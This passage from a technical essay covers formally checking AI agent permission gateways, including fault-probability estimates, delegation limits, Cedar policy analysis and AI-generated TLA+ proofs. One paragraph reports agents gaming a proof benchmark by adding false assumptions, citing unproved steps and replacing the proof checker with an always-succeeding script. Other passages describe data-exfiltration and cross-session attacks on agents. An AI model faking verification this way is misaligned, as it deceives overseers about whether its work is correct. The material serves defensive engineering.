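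*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) calls this kind of combination pooling and notes that it requires no forgery. The property has to state that all three confirmations belong to the same email. A check of this corrected property needs two candidate emails to find the fault, but a check of the original would pass with any number. The paper also covers cases where someone revokes an approval or changes a target after an agent has seen a valid justification. Confirmations that were valid when A planned the email may therefore be invalid by the time it is sent, so the property has to require that they are valid at that point.

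A system that enforces its policy perfectly can still allow the wrong actions if the policy is wrong. *AgentCap* (2026) guarantees that an action reaches a tool only if it satisfies the configured policy. Whoever writes the policy must correctly identify which actions a task may involve and which sources can justify sensitive details such as a recipient. If they trust the wrong source, an email can go to the wrong person without violating the guarantee. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* assumes that the user's intention can be faithfully expressed in formal terms, and acknowledges that translating open-ended language into such terms is still a research problem.

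Taking the property from the software carries a different risk, because the property can be weaker than the one the general protocol requires. About 79 percent of Specula's properties describe how the code is supposed to behave rather than the protocol it implements. Databases like MongoDB usually count a change as committed only once most machines have saved it to disk, but MongoDB can be set to count a change once most machines have it in memory, which is faster. Specula found evidence in the project's history that this was deliberate and adopted a weaker property.

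That was reasonable for MongoDB, whose developers had knowingly accepted the risk. But suppose a permission system lets B's queued email go out after the person has revoked B's permission, and a code comment describes this as normal. A tool that infers properties from the code could treat the behavior as correct and stop reporting it, even if the person expected the revocation to stop the email.

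## Estimating the remaining doubt and reducing it

Premise 2 can be false even when the model matches the software and the property rules out the right harm. An engineer deciding whether to deploy a permission system needs some idea of how likely the premise is to be false.

### Why millions of states give no failure rate

Patil's larger check of *SentinelAgent* covered about 2.7 million states without a violation. That looks like 2.7 million tests without a failure, and testers have a standard way to estimate a failure rate from such a record. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that handles 4,602 demands in a row without failing. A program that failed once in 1,000 demands would do this only 1 percent of the time, since 0.999^4602 is about 0.01. The tester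 can therefore claim with 99 percent confidence that the true rate is lower. The same arithmetic for 2.7 million states would give a rate below about one in 600,000.

But the arithmetic requires each situation to come up in testing as often as in real use. TLC checks each state once, whether the deployed system would be in it constantly or never reach it. It checks no states outside the scope, which are the ones premise 2 is about. The number of states also depends on how the engineer wrote the model. Adding a yes-or-no entry that affects nothing, such as whether the office lights are on, can double the number of states and so halve the supposed failure rate.

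### What a clean check does to an earlier doubt

A clean check can still change how likely it is that the design has a fault. Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that the model violates the property at some size. Let *r* be the chance that the scope would expose the violation if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation after a clean check is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

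Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.95. Of 1,000 such designs, 300 have a violation, and the check exposes 285 of them. That leaves 715 designs that pass, 15 of which have a violation, or about 2 percent. If *r* is only 0.7, 790 designs pass and 90 of them have a violation, or about 11 percent. Other values give these results:

| Doubt before the check | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
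| 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 60% | 43% | 31% | 7% |

*Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) applies the same reasoning to ordinary tests. Its counterpart of *r* is testability, the probability that a program fails a test if it has a fault. The paper points out that the tests don't need to resemble real use, so testers can choose those best at revealing faults. A bounded check can therefore count as evidence that a design has no faults, even though it can't provide a failure rate.

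The formula assumes that the design passed the check the first time. Usually, though, the engineer has already used the same check to find and repair faults, so any that remain are ones it couldn't expose. If the check catches 19 of every 20 faults and has found six, it has missed about 0.3 on average, which leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one remains. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) are stricter in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. If the final assessment reveals a fault in a component that is supposed to be free of critical faults, they require replacing the whole component.

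### Where the two numbers could come from

Ideally, *p* would come from experience. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be fault-free after extensive use. Bertolino and Strigini observed in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998) that nobody was collecting suitable statistics, and agent permission systems are too new to have a long record. The evidence so far suggests that 0.3 is optimistic for a new design. In Zheng and colleagues' study of agent protocols, 35 of the 45 applicable security checks failed, although many of the failures reflect requirements missing from the specifications. If that 78 percent failure rate is used as *p*, a clean check with an *r* of 0.95 still leaves a 15 percent chance of a violation.

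The catch rates from the mutation experiments may overestimate *r* for a permission system, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

Reviews and tests before the check can also lower *r*, because they remove easy faults first. Suppose that 90 of every 100 faults show up in small instances. If earlier reviews remove 80 of those 90 but only two of the other ten, 18 faults remain, and the check can catch only ten of them. Its catch rate is then 56 percent instead of 90. With *p* at 0.3, a check that finds no violation still leaves a 16 percent chance that one exists.

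An engineer can estimate *r* for a particular model by inserting faults into it and counting how many the check exposes. The estimate accounts for weak properties, but it depends on which faults the engineer inserts. If half of them are limits of 100 levels, which the check misses, the estimate will be at most 0.5.

These numbers are therefore better for comparing options than for predicting outcomes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly concludes that practitioners doubt the reliability of absolute probabilities in safety arguments generally, but that relative ones can still inform a decision. For example, the table suggests that raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.95 reduces the doubt about fivefold when *p* is 0.3, which may justify an extra week of work on the model.

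### Confidence that there are no faults

An estimate of the chance that a system has no faults has one large advantage over a failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain it with a formula for the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure. If *c* is the probability that the software has no relevant faults, and *f* is the chance that it fails on a task if it does have one, the formula is

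*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*)^*n*.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first doesn't. Someone who is 98 percent confident that a system is fault-free can be at least 98 percent confident that it will never fail. If the system merely has a low failure rate, its chance of never failing keeps falling toward zero the more it is used. In an example from Bertolino and Strigini, 400 airliners make 3.6 million flights over 30 years. If a component fails on one flight in ten million, the chance of at least one failure is still 30 percent.

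Bertolino and Strigini add that even 99 percent confidence does not indicate how bad the remaining 1 percent case would be. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. A clean check therefore does not justify skipping tests of the running software.

Use without failures can add to the initial confidence in a system. Rushby and colleagues propose extending a deployment in stages, so that each period without failures supports the next, larger one. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a system has no faults, and it has completed 1,000 tasks without a violation. With the least favorable value of *f*, their formula gives at least a 97 percent chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks without a violation, and at least a 92 percent chance for the next 10,000. *Bootstrapping confidence in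 future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this into a method for introducing a new type of system while keeping the risk acceptable.

The method suits airliners because each additional aircraft of the same type makes the same kind of flight. It works for agents if a company expands by adding separate teams of the same size. A thousand teams of three agents provide evidence about the next team of three, but very little about a single team of 3,000. The company also has to notice violations when they happen.

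### When an attacker looks for the fault

If a clean check leaves a 2 percent chance of a violation, multiplying that by the small chance that anyone triggers it works for accidents but not for deliberate attacks. Suppose a fault requires a combination of events that comes up once in a million tasks. A company whose agents complete 1,000 tasks a day would encounter it by accident about once in three years, but an attacker who knows the combination can produce it on the first day.

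Attackers can also choose their targets. If 1,000 independently designed systems each have a 2 percent chance of a violation, about 20 of them have one, and an attacker can try them all. *Bounded Agents* assumes an attacker who can watch which actions succeed and fail to find the limits of an agent's authority. If a company publishes that it checked chains of up to three links, an attacker might start by trying chains of four links.

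Littlewood and Rushby analyze a system with two layers of protection, a complex component that sometimes fails and a very simple backup that is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no critical faults. If the complex component fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one-in-100 chance that the backup is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup is imperfect doesn't depend on the particular demand. They add an allowance for causes that would affect both layers, such as a misunderstood requirement.

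In an agent system, the language model could be the complex component and the gateway the simple backup. If an attacker can make the model request a forbidden action every time, the model's failure rate rises to one, and only the one-in-100 doubt about the gateway remains. *Bounded Agents* tests this situation by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into an agent's work. Without protection, 75 to 100 percent of the attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the setting, while none succeeded with the paper's gateway in place.

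### Keeping the deployment within the checked limits

Premise 2 becomes unnecessary if the deployed system can't leave the scope of the check. If an engineer has checked every behavior with up to four agents and the gateway blocks a fifth, the check covers every size the deployment can have. The model should include this limit, and the check should let an agent try to exceed it, because the code that enforces it could also be faulty.

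The delegation budget in *Bounded Agents* limits irreversible effects, blast radius, delegation depth, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across domains, and computing cost for each session. An agent can't raise these limits, and a sub-agent never gets higher ones than the agent above it. Tests of 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight links, all gave the expected result. With a depth ceiling of three, an engineer would need to check chains of up to three links and an attempt to add a fourth.

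A limit on delegation depth doesn't limit the number of agents. If a lead agent has ten sub-agents, each of those has ten, and each of those has ten more, the team has 1,111 agents. A deployment stays within the scope only if the gateway limits every dimension that the check limited.

The budget also applies to one session at a time. In one attack in *Bounded Agents*, an agent reads confidential data in one session and sends it out in another, and the gateway allows this. Per-session limits are therefore enough only if sessions can't affect each other through, say, a shared folder or an agent's long-term memory.

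Some current products have simpler limits. LangGraph stops a run after a configurable number of steps, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an option to limit the number of turns. These settings mainly prevent endless loops and high bills. They don't limit how many grants are in force when a run begins. Limits on the number of approval requests seem rarer, judging by Kodathala and colleagues' audit.

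Some dimensions can't be limited to the checked scope. A gateway can safely refuse a new grant, but if it refused a third revocation because the scope allowed only two, an agent would keep access it should have lost. A company also can't limit how many employees leave in one day, how far back its records have to go, or how many malicious texts an attacker writes. For these dimensions, the engineer needs a proof or has to accept some doubt.

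### Proofs written by AI

Proving the property for every size removes the need for premise 2 without restricting the deployment. The usual method is induction, as in the proof of attenuation. The property is often too weak to prove by induction directly, so the engineer has to find an inductive invariant, which is a stronger statement that every permitted step preserves.

The TLAPS-Bench benchmark contains an example from a model of the Etcd database's version of Raft. The property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term, which is a numbered period between elections. The proof needs two further facts: every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one server, so two leaders in the same term would require that server to have voted twice. Most of the expertise such a proof requires goes into finding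 facts like these.

In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI can prove properties of TLA+ models. They collected 265 properties from 95 TLA+ models of real systems and protocols, and tested OpenAI's models on 70 of the harder ones. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70 in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. All of Sol's attempts cost about $330, or about $11 for each property it proved.

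That 44 percent success rate probably understates what AI can do for a permission system. The researchers retire problems once AI has solved them, and most of the other 195 properties come from retired problems. Many retired problems concern models of fewer than 200 lines, including models of locks and resource allocators. The 12 models in the test have between 356 and 1,840 lines. A model of the running example would be closer to the retired problems.

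More detailed models are harder to prove correct. Sol proved nothing about either of the two ZooKeeper models, one of which follows the software closely. Astra proved two properties of that detailed model by treating recorded votes and votes still in transit as the same kind of claim. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker AI model, wrote about 13,000 lines on the same two properties and proved neither. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a simple model that AI can prove correct and a detailed one that better supports premise 3.

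Most failed attempts were incomplete proofs, but some were dishonest. One agent added a false assumption from which anything can be proved, another relied on a step it had never proved, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. Cheng and colleagues prevent this by making the model and property read-only, tracing every step a proof depends on, and rechecking the result in a fresh environment. An engineer who asks AI for a proof needs the same precautions.

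Preparing the benchmark also uncovered 46 problems in the TLA+ models, most of which engineers had already checked heavily. In MongoDB's model, an agent found that a single transaction could go through two routers that read the data as of different times, which breaks a consistency rule. The earlier checks had allowed only one router. Premise 2 was false for that scope, and adding a second router would have been enough to reveal the problem.

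### Complete analysis of single decisions

Some tools avoid a scope by answering a narrower question. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, expresses rules about who may do what. A request succeeds if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. This rule stops an agent that has read private data from sending anything outside:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
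when { context.readPrivate && resource.external };
```

An analyzer can translate a set of such rules into a formula in which the request and the data it depends on are unknowns. A solver then determines whether any request would produce a particular outcome. For example, an engineer can check whether a new version of the policy permits anything the old one refused. The answer covers every possible request, however many agents and files the company has. This is possible because Cedar has no loops or recursion, so a single decision depends on a limited number of facts.

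The analysis doesn't cover how those facts came about. It can show that the gateway refuses every outside email once "readPrivate" is true, but not that the system sets "readPrivate" whenever an agent reads a private file. It can't detect that a revocation left an old grant in the record, because it takes the record as given. A bounded check or an inductive proof still has to cover the steps that change the data. This is a smaller task than checking the whole system, because the engineer no longer has to include every detail of the policy.

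Rules about sequences also block only the sequences they list. *Bounded Agents* blocks prohibited pairs of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside. It stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks in a public benchmark when the list was complete, but 39.9 percent of them succeeded when one pair was missing.

### A report of one check

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask developers which parts of their argument are weakest, and ideally form their own view before reading the answer. A report on a bounded check can state its claim explicitly and identify the weakest parts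 of its argument in about a page. The following report, with invented details, covers a version of the running example that uses the path rule and requires one approval for each email.

TLC found no violation of two properties: every agent that can use a permission has an unbroken chain of current grants from the person, and every email sent has a current approval for that exact email. TLC also produced examples of normal operation, including an approved email and a revoked grant.

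**Versions.** Model 7, gateway software 2.3, and the access policy of November 30, 2026.

**Scope.**

| Dimension | Checked | Deployed | Reason for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a session | 4 | At most 4 | The gateway refuses a fifth |
| Links in a chain | 4 | At most 4 | A longer chain would repeat an agent |
| Permissions | 2 | 12 | Neither property combines permissions, and no permission affects another |
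| People | 3 | 40 | A request involves a requester, a reviewer and the reviewer's manager |
| Open requests | 2 | Up to 20 | TLC ran out of memory with three |
| Revocations in one step | 2 | No limit | Enough for two to overlap; no proof for more |
| Steps | No limit | No limit | TLC reached every state of the model |
| Sessions | 1 | 500 a day | Sessions share no grants or approvals |

**Doubt about premise 2.** The check exposed 46 of 50 inserted faults. The four it missed all require a third open request. If *p* is 0.3 and *r* is between 0.7 and 0.92, the chance of a violation at a larger size is 3 to 11 percent. These figures are rough judgments.

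Some doubt remains about premise 3. The model permits everything in the logs of 1,200 sessions, but none of those sessions includes a revocation that arrives while an approval is waiting. Tests found no grants or approvals shared between sessions, but there is no proof that sharing is impossible.

Some doubt remains about premise 4 because the properties don't restrict what an approved email contains or what information agents pass to each other. They also don't cover reviewers who approve without reading.

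The engineers have the least confidence in premise 3, because the logs don't include a grant being revoked while an approval is waiting, which is the case where a mistake seems most likely. Before the system goes live, they will run this case and compare the new log with the model.
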